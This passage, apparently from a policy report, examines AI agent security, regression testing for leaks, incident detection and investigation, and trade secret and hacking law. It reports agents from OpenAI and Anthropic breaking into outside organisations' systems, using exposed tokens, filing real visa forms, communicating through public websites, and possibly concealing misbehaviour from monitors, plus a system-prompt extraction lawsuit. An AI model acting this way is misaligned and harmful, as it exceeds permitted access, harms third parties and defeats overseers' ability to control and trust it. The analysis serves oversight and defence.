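The main objection to these limits is that a useful agent needs broad access. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent works out its own steps from a written request, and those steps may lead it to files and websites that nobody expected.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable when a company deploys it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that permissions have to change as the task develops, and that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on the word "sensitive", which has no exact definition. Existing tools that translate such rules into enforceable policies typically rely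 on a language model's unchecked output.

A company can start with narrow permissions and extend them as it learns what the agent needs, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. It can also grant extra access for one action at a time, but somebody has to judge each request, which leads to approval fatigue. The objection to limiting access is strongest for a general assistant that might do anything for anyone. It is weaker for the purchasing assistant, which does a handful of jobs repeatedly, because a manager could write the permissions for each job by hand.

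Others object that capable agents will find flaws in the controls, as OpenAI's agents did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI had not applied the principles to the shared services around its sandboxes. That is correct, but almost any escape could be explained that way, and the paper admits that thorough containment is hard to build around large, general-purpose services.

The better argument for limiting what an agent can reach is that people can inspect and improve the controls. An engineer can read and test a rule, and removing a permission never adds a new one if the rest of the system stays the same. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because training on one narrow task can change its behaviour on other tasks.

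### The state of official guidance

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate was still referring readers to the joint guidance from May. For lists of what could go wrong, it points to OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and its further reading includes the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. But the Directorate warns that existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, concentrate on the model and may miss attacks specific to agents.

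NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November 2026. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses and plans to release more material as it is ready. It aims to produce a practice guide built around working examples.

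Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents that a company runs itself and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. The guide could therefore help a manufacturer control its purchasing assistant, but would be of little use against a stranger's agent trying the manufacturer's passwords.

### Why keys and excess access keep recurring

Permissions tend to grow over time because too little access causes an error message on the first day, which somebody fixes, while too much causes no visible problem until an agent or an attacker uses it. Long-lived keys persist for a similar reason. NIST observes that they are often the fastest way to get a trial working, and a successful trial can go into daily use with the same keys.

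Agents are unusually good at finding leftover credentials. An employee who can't open a file will usually ask someone, while an agent may search every folder it can read and try whatever key it finds. OpenAI reports that one of its agents used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, two months before the break-in, while looking for a file it needed for a training task. The token was valid, so the agent didn't have to bypass any protection to use it.

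An exposed key often harms someone other than the person who exposed it. Tokens published by Hugging Face's users, for example, helped the agents get into Hugging Face. A company that replaces its own keys every hour can still have its confidential prices leaked through a supplier that keeps the same password for years.

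## Testing for changed behaviour, and finding out when data has been exposed

Limiting an agent's access doesn't help a company notice when the agent starts using that access differently. The developer may replace the model behind the purchasing assistant, or the company may rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect a new tool. Any of these can change what the assistant discloses without causing an error message. Software engineers look for unwanted changes with regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change.

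### Rerunning the same tests

The manufacturer could write 200 practice tasks with invented suppliers and prices. In one of them, the assistant negotiates with Supplier B while its file contains Supplier A's price of €4.37. A program searches every outgoing message for that number, and a person or a second model checks for indirect disclosures, such as "8% below your quote". The check has to cover the messages as well as the agent's own report, which was wrong in the refund test.

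The company should also rerun the set when it changes the software around the model, since the same model can overreach far more in one product than in another. Some tasks should begin with a long history of earlier steps, because agents can drift during a long job. Many developers let customers keep using a specific version of a model for a while, which gives the company time to test the new version before switching.

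Suppose the old version leaks in 2 of 200 tasks and the new one in 8 of 200. If the two were equally prone to leaking, each of the ten leaks would be equally likely to come from either version, and the new one would account for eight or more of them about 5.5% of the time. The company should read those eight messages, but the counts alone are weak evidence of a change. If it treats every one-in-twenty result as an alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over twelve monthly updates. Detecting a small change takes far more runs, about 2,300 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

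A fixed set of tests covers only the failures somebody thought of, so the company should add a test after every incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. If somebody had noticed the first ones, a test written then could have caught the later ones.

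*Toward a public science of model behavior* argues that developers should start by measuring the behaviour they want to shape. It points to public capability benchmarks, which let outsiders check developers' claims. A company's private tests don't let outsiders do this, but a developer can't train a model to pass tests the developer hasn't seen.

### Rare failures

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

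(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. For a purchasing assistant that writes 60 external emails a day, it works out like this:

| Test runs without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks at that rate |
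|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nearly two a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One every six working days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | One every eleven weeks |

Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found that Claude had entered real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would miss this behaviour about 96% of the time, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

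These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent and equally risky. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise. Counting those four as one event leaves three events, or one in 47,000 runs, and the tester would then need about 141,000 runs. The risk also varied between exercises, since all six runs came from three scenarios that one supplier had built. A test without those scenarios might never have shown a break-in, however often Anthropic ran it. The rate also does not apply to office work.

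Testers can find rare failures sooner by concentrating on situations where they are more likely, such as a negotiation in which the system can see a rival's price. The failure rate in those tests will be higher than in ordinary work, so testers can't use it to predict how many leaks to expect, though it is still useful for comparing versions of the system.

### Records of what the agent read and sent

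Testing can't rule out a rare leak, so the company also needs records that let it reconstruct one. For each task, the purchasing assistant's log should hold the buyer's request, the model version and instructions, every file and web page the assistant read, and every message it sent and its recipients.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a planted instruction; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. If the assistant quotes Supplier A's price to Supplier B, the cause might be a hidden instruction on B's website. The company can check this only if the log contains the page as the assistant read it, because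 B may have changed the page since.

A complete log is also a copy of everything confidential that the assistant has read. It needs tighter access controls than the price file, and the assistant must not be able to alter it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security and protect them accordingly.

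Someone must also read the log. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that agents do so much, so quickly, that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and later, with a Redwood Research employee, three weeks testing OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both.

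Simple counts, like the one that exposed the intruder at WorkOS, can supplement them, because nobody has to judge what the agent was trying to do.

### How long discovery took

The delays in 2026 ranged from days to months:

| Case | First known intrusion | Discovery | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Up to 5 days; 9 days to trace | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it |
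| Claude at three organisations | April | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Three of OpenAI's June cases | June | August or September | One to four months | OpenAI |
| Researcher's agent at WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | 5 days | WorkOS |

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that, in the cases known by early August, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months. Only two victims in the table noticed the intrusions themselves, both within days, while developers took months to find most of the rest. But the table includes only intrusions that somebody found, so the typical delay may be longer.

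Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the difficulty of the search does not explain the delay. Evidence of the earliest incident had been in its records since April. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring and more thorough review of its logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own break-in, and OpenAI's disclosure followed Hugging Face's discovery of an intruder. The three organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents therefore learned of them partly because Hugging Face, a company they may have had no connection with, was monitoring its own systems.

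Outside researchers discovered some unpredictable agent behaviour before the companies' own monitoring did, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. By September, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. In CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, Reuters took this as a sign that the full extent of the hacks may not yet be known.

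### Owners who use no AI

A company that has banned AI tools may still depend on an AI developer to learn that an agent has read its files. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, describes an advisory that India's Computer Emergency Response Team issued on 15 October. Agents that unnamed AI developers were using for research and evaluation had read business records, including confidential material, at real Indian organisations. The organisations learned of the access only when the developers reviewed their own records and reported it.

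Copying a price file doesn't interrupt anything, so monitoring for malware or downtime won't reveal it. The article recommends testing whether security staff would detect unusual bulk reading. If an account that normally opens 20 records a day opens 5,000, somebody should find out why. The owner could also plant a bait password, as Dragos did, and treat any attempt to use it as evidence of an intruder.

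Detection has to be fast to prevent the loss. The article cites a campaign against print-management software in which an attacker had control of a school's network seven minutes after getting in. People directed that attack deliberately, but a developer's agent could presumably move as quickly. An owner that doesn't detect the intrusion in those minutes has to rely on someone else to report it.

A late notice is of little use to an owner that has already deleted its access logs. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. An organisation that kept its logs for 90 days could look back only as far as 28 April, so it might have had no record of an intrusion earlier in April. Anthropic also hadn't been able to reach one of the three organisations when it published its findings. Owners can reduce both problems at little cost by keeping logs for longer and publishing a security contact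 address that someone monitors.

The article proposes that a notice should identify the system the agent reached, the approximate time, the kinds of data, the credential or method the agent used, what the operator did to stop it and what evidence remains. The notice should also separate what is known from what is uncertain. The owner of a trade secret would also need to know who still has a copy, because the developer's records of the intrusion may contain the secret.

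### Who investigates

Discovering an intrusion doesn't explain why the agent caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who examined worrying behaviour closely have mostly found benign explanations. *Model Incrimination* proposes reading the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then changing the environment to test them. For example, if the purchasing assistant quotes a rival's price, an investigator could add a line saying the price is confidential and rerun the task. Investigators can't observe the true cause directly, so they rely on several independent experiments giving the same answer.

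On 28 July METR called for outside researchers to lead such investigations after serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants the investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

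METR began its own inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in the next day, with Redwood Research. The result, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), shows how far the terms fell short of its proposal:

| What METR wanted investigators to have or do | What happened in the first inquiry |
|---|---|
| Complete records of the agents' activity | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later |
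| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions while the investigators were on site, six days in all |
| A search for causes in the training | Out of scope, including whether training to collaborate explained the agents' teamwork |
| A judgement on the developer's planned fixes | Out of scope |

The three investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI first invited them for two days and later asked them back twice. It chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

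The investigators had too much material to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. METR couldn't rule out that some of them had lied. The investigators themselves misunderstood a recurring term in the agents' messages until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

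Even under these terms, the inquiry changed the account of the break-in. OpenAI had said the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. An agent with that aim has reason to read source code and internal documents that an agent looking only for answers might ignore.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems is better evidence of how serious the incident was. In Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Representative Greg Casar objects that "six days of supervised access" for hand-picked investigators is no substitute for releasing the records publicly. Responding to such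 criticism, OpenAI said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would improve its support for future inquiries.

METR's dependence on the companies it investigates is harder to fix. METR acknowledges in its report that the team worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies could give outside experts access to their systems, since such experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems that contain their owners' intellectual property.

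METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's first will be the consulting firm Accenture, which will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

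Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, because no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. With that power, investigators could also ask questions that a developer leaves out. The seven questions in the first inquiry covered the models, their instructions, the test, the sequence of events, and the agents' cooperation, reasoning and concealment, but not whose data the agents had copied or where the copies were.

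## Trade secret and computer misuse law when the actor is a machine

A company whose confidential file reaches an outsider can usually turn to trade secret law, which protects the information, and computer misuse law, which punishes unauthorised access to the computer that held it. Legislators wrote both with people in mind, such as an employee who copies a customer list before resigning or a hacker who guesses a password. Liability under both depends largely on what somebody knew or intended. But when the purchasing assistant quotes one supplier's price to another, or uses a password it found in an old email, nobody at the company has decided that it should.

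### What counts as taking a trade secret

The main federal trade secret law in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The European Union adopted a directive on trade secrets the same year, which member states apply through their own laws. *Trade Secret Confidentiality Using Artificial Intelligence and AI Tools* (2025), a paper from the International Trademark Association, links both definitions of a trade secret to the 1994 trade agreement TRIPS. Information qualifies if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. TRIPS doesn't define "reasonable", so each country can set its own standard.

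The two laws differ more on misappropriation, the wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure of a secret:

| | US Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a secret | Wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it came by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or electronic espionage | Wrongful if it happens through unauthorised access or copying, or other conduct contrary to honest commercial practice |
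| Using or disclosing it | Wrongful if the person used improper means, or knew or had reason to know that the secret came that way or under a duty of secrecy | Wrongful if the person acquired it unlawfully, breaks a duty of confidence, or ought to have known that the source was acting unlawfully |
| Learning it by accident | Wrongful to use or disclose it after finding out, unless the person has already changed position materially | No specific rule |
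| Reverse engineering and independent discovery | Lawful | Lawful |

People have "reason to know" something if a reasonable person with the same facts would have known it. A company can therefore lose a civil case in the United States without having planned any misappropriation. The remedies INTA lists are damages, court orders against further use, seizure in some cases, and punitive damages for wilful misappropriation.

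### When the assistant leaks its owner's prices

Suppose the assistant tells Supplier B that Supplier A charges €4.37 for a bearing. To sue B for using the price, the manufacturer has to show that it took reasonable measures to protect it. The leak alone doesn't prove that it failed to, because otherwise nobody could sue over a stolen secret. But B's lawyers would look closely at what the assistant could do. In its original form, it ran under the buyer's login and could open the whole price file, read web pages written by outsiders, and email anyone without review. A company that gave a new temporary worker the same powers would have trouble showing that its measures were reasonable.

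The manufacturer has a better argument if the assistant has its own account, can see prices for only one part, and needs the buyer's approval for every outside email. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits when they update their trade secret protections, and calls the courts' guidance on liability uncertain. A judge might also treat the Australian Signals Directorate's advice as evidence of what a careful company does, though it isn't law. INTA warns that if a company restricts AI tools too tightly, its engineers may use them anyway on their own, which creates a greater risk than the company started with.

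The manufacturer also needs the price to still be a secret. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners who disclose a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it lose their property right in it. If B's supply contract requires it to keep the manufacturer's information confidential, B has such a duty. If not, the American rule on accidents may still help. Suppose the buyer tells B the morning after sending the email that it was a mistake. B now knows that the price is confidential and was disclosed by accident, so B may not use it unless B has already materially changed its position, for example by signing a contract in reliance on the figure. Before the warning, B probably had no reason to suspect anything, because buyers often quote rival offers.

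B could reply that there was no accident, since the manufacturer's own assistant sent the price while bargaining on its behalf. A court would then have to decide whether a message that nobody chose to send was a mistake or the company's own disclosure. The manufacturer would have a weaker case in the EU, where the directive has no rule for accidents. In both places it would also have to prove that B used the price, which is difficult if B just quotes €4.30 the following week.

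Supplier A could also sue, because it had quoted its price in confidence. The manufacturer couldn't easily defend itself by pleading that it didn't know about the email, because it needed to know only that A had given it the price under a duty of secrecy, and it did. Its remaining defence is that the assistant's disclosure was not the manufacturer's own act.

### OpenEvidence v Pathway Medical

A Massachusetts lawsuit raised the question of what happens when a model discloses a secret to a competitor who asks for it. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly obtaining the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used a medical practitioner's credentials to gain access and then repeatedly asked the chatbot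 for its instructions. OpenEvidence called these requests prompt injection, although they were typed directly into the chatbot rather than hidden in material it would read later.

Pathway replied that asking questions through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, as JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* explains. A company may buy a rival's machine and take it apart, and Pathway argued in effect that it had done the same with a chatbot. That argument would be strong if the chatbot were open to everyone, but it is weaker if Pathway did use a practitioner's credentials, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

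Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) raises a more awkward question for OpenEvidence: whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret. OpenEvidence had taken a protective measure by restricting access to medical providers, but if the allegations are true, its own model gave the text to someone who kept asking.

The case ended without an answer because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to bring the suit again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it planned to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity, which it accuses of similar conduct. The dispute is still a warning for the manufacturer. If suppliers can talk to the assistant, telling it never to reveal the price file is a much weaker measure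 than not giving it access to the file.

### When the assistant brings back a competitor's file

Now suppose the buyer asks what a competitor pays for bearings. The assistant finds the competitor's password to a supplier's ordering site in an old email, logs in and downloads the competitor's price list. A person who did this would be using improper means. Under the American test, the manufacturer's position depends on what its staff know at each stage:

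1. At 10:00 the assistant downloads the list. Nobody at the manufacturer knows about it.
2. At 10:05 the assistant reports that the competitor pays €3.90. A bare figure could have come from a trade magazine, so the buyer may have no reason to suspect anything. If the assistant attaches a list marked "confidential", he does.
3. Two weeks later, the competitor's lawyer writes to complain. Any use of the list after that is misappropriation.

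The assistant could do most of the harm before anyone knows, by using the €3.90 figure in its own emails to suppliers. But its log records the borrowed password from the first minute. A court could find that a company holding such a record had reason to know, although a log that nobody opened is weaker evidence than a letter that somebody answered. A manufacturer that keeps good logs to trace leaks is therefore also collecting evidence against itself, and deleting them would probably look no better in court.

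The EU directive's wording on unauthorised access doesn't mention knowledge, so the competitor could argue that the acquisition was unlawful at 10:00, whatever anyone knew, and ask a court to order the manufacturer to delete the list. To get damages, it would have to show that the manufacturer knew or ought to have known.

Both tests cover what happens to a secret after someone has taken it, so they fit the developers' incidents better than might be expected. OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face in July, and nobody has shown that a person at OpenAI decided to take them. But OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July. If the code contained trade secrets, any use or disclosure after that date would have been hard for OpenAI to defend, because its staff knew where the code had come from.

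### Secrets that no person knows

An AI system can also produce valuable information that nobody at its owner's company has seen. Brookings' *Can AI systems create trade secrets that no human is aware of?* (2024) argues that such information can still be a trade secret. The American definitions refer to information that others don't generally know, and don't require the owner to know it. In the article's example, an AI system finds a promising drug formula before any employee has looked at the result. If the formula weren't a trade secret, a dishonest insider could copy it and sell it to a rival without misappropriating anything, which the article says would defy common sense. The EU directive supports the same conclusion, because it defines the holder of a secret as the person who lawfully controls it.

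Owning a trade secret is of limited use if the owner can't describe it. A US appeals court held in 2021 that anyone suing over a trade secret must describe it precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the trade and to let the defendant see its boundaries. Brookings applies this to a share-trading system whose methods have changed so much since launch that its programmers can no longer explain them. If somebody copied the system, its owner would have to find out how it works before suing, because telling the court that it works well would not be enough.

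The purchasing assistant might similarly learn from years of email that Supplier B gives its best discounts in the last week of a quarter. While that pattern exists only in the model's weights, the manufacturer may own a secret it doesn't know about. If the assistant then discloses the pattern to Supplier C, the manufacturer can't claim a leak until somebody identifies the secret.

### Authorised and unauthorised access

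The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest provision applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information. Other provisions require more, such as an intent to defraud. Victims can also sue for compensation, usually if they have lost at least $5,000, but the losses that count are mainly the costs of investigation, repair and interruption. The competitor could claim the cost of finding out how the assistant got in, but probably not the value of its prices.

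In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, and not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason.

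This makes the Act much narrower than the ordinary idea of authorisation. If an office assistant with permission for two folders reads a third that its login also opens, it has exceeded its permission but probably hasn't broken the Act, because nothing barred it from that folder. If it opens a locked folder with a colleague's password, it has entered an area closed to it. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put an area off limits, so the Act may not help a company that relies on a policy and leaves its folders unlocked.

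### Amazon v Perplexity

The leading American case on whether an AI agent "accesses" a website is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, filed in November 2025. Perplexity sells a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can look for products on Amazon's site when a user asks it to. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't allow this, and Perplexity declined to make the browser identify itself, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon users' accounts (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law*, 2026). Her order never took effect, because higher courts suspended it during the appeal.

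An earlier case had favoured Amazon. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a website may withdraw an outside company's access even if users choose to share their passwords with that company. If the company keeps accessing the site after receiving a letter demanding that it stop, its access is unauthorised, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

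On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit nevertheless cancelled the order against Perplexity, because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of such browsers into criminals.

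The court limited its ruling to "access" under the Act and the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider but also lost that request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon changed its approach in its amended complaint of 21 September. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August reasoning would not protect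 a version of the Assistant that contacts Amazon from Perplexity's own servers.

EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling as technically sensible. Eric Goldman, who publishes the blog where McCarthy's analysis appeared, is less sure about it. He points out that if Perplexity isn't responsible, Amazon might sue Perplexity's users instead, and that other developers won't know how much help they can give an agent before a court treats them as the one acting.

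For the manufacturer, the ruling is a risk as well as a protection. If the purchasing assistant works through the buyer's browser and enters a part of a supplier's site that it shouldn't, a court that followed the Ninth Circuit could hold that the buyer, not the assistant's developer, had accessed it. The buyer could still say that he never intended that access. But his employer may have agreed to the supplier's terms of use, and a breach of contract doesn't usually require intent. LinkedIn lost its hacking claim against hiQ, a company that had collected public data from its site. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction on its contract claim.

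### The missing intention

Unlike in the Amazon case, no user asked the test agents that broke into Hugging Face to go there, and the agents did not reach its servers through a user's browser. Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. If an agent is only a tool, however, liability requires a person who used it to break in. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports law firms' view that no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

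In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI and how the incident differed from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released an experimental program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He hadn't meant it to do so much damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction under the same Act in 1991 because the Act required only that he intended the unauthorised access. The OpenAI incident differs because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI ran its agents in a test and tried, inadequately, to keep them inside it.

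The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires even more knowledge for its basic offence:

| Offence | What a person must have intended or known | Problem if the agent acted unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| US Act, obtaining information | Intended the access | Nobody intended to enter that system |
| US Act, reckless damage | Intended the access, and was reckless about damage | Nobody intended to enter, and copying a file may not count as damage |
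| UK Act, unauthorised access | Intended to gain access to a program or data, and knew that the access was unauthorised | Nobody at the developer may have known about the entry until afterwards |
| UK Act, impairing a computer | Knew that the act was unauthorised, and intended to impair a computer or was reckless about it | Nobody knew about the act, and copying a file usually impairs nothing |

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* discusses a possible gap in British law and whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious harm. The Computer Misuse Act gives victims no right to sue, so a British company would have to rely on other claims, such as breach of confidence. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) concludes that American hacking law, like British law, assumes that a human intended the break-in,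 and that Congress may need to act.

### Why an employee's break-in would be different

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, it would be easier to determine who was legally responsible. Under agency law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the law often treats what they learn on the job as the employer's knowledge. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told readers of Transformer that OpenAI would be liable for such an employee, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently.

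The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in agency law it means someone, usually a person or a company, who acts on another's behalf. A program connected to an email account isn't an agent in this sense, however independently it works. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, so if none of them had it, prosecutors usually have no intent to attribute to the company.

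Courts could close this gap by treating the model as if it were an employee, which would make its reasoning text important evidence. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and an OpenAI agent noted that its exploit was out of scope before carrying on. If an employee had written either note, it would be strong evidence of intent. Matthew Tokson, another law professor quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human.

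### Whether a known risk can replace intention

Other lawyers look for the guilty state of mind earlier, when people decided to run the system. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares these people to tiger owners who leave the cage unlocked. The owners may not have intended what the tiger did, but they knew it could happen, so they are responsible. OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take control of the shared server by early July, and they restarted the tests two days after discovering the takeover.

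Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a recklessness provision in the American hacking law could apply to a company that deliberately switches off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world. But that provision requires somebody to access a computer intentionally and then cause damage recklessly, so it doesn't easily fit a company that was reckless about whether its agents would get in.

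Comparing the system to a tiger has a similar weakness. Keepers of dangerous animals are traditionally liable for the harm even if they were not careless, so the comparison supports an order to pay compensation. But it doesn't show that the keeper had a state of mind close to a burglar's, which a hacking charge requires.

Knowing about a risk is far from intending the harm. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs. If it repeated the same runs under the same conditions, it should expect about six more, and the chance of none would be about 0.25% (e⁻⁶). Anthropic would be practically certain that some run would break in, even though any single run would almost certainly be harmless. Carmakers similarly know that some of their cars will kill people, but nobody charges them with murder for selling cars. A prosecutor would need to show that somebody knew much more about a particular run.

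US authorities have shown little interest in prosecuting companies for what their models do. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, the Los Angeles Times reports. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told AFP that a criminal case would probably fail, because the company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. That is a demanding version of recklessness, which often requires only consciously ignoring a serious risk.

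Calo expects later defendants to have a harder time than OpenAI, because proving that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Meta and Google have since disclosed that their own models broke into other companies' systems. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. But foreseeability matters most in negligence claims, which don't require the company to have intended or known about the break-in.

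### California's ban on blaming the machine

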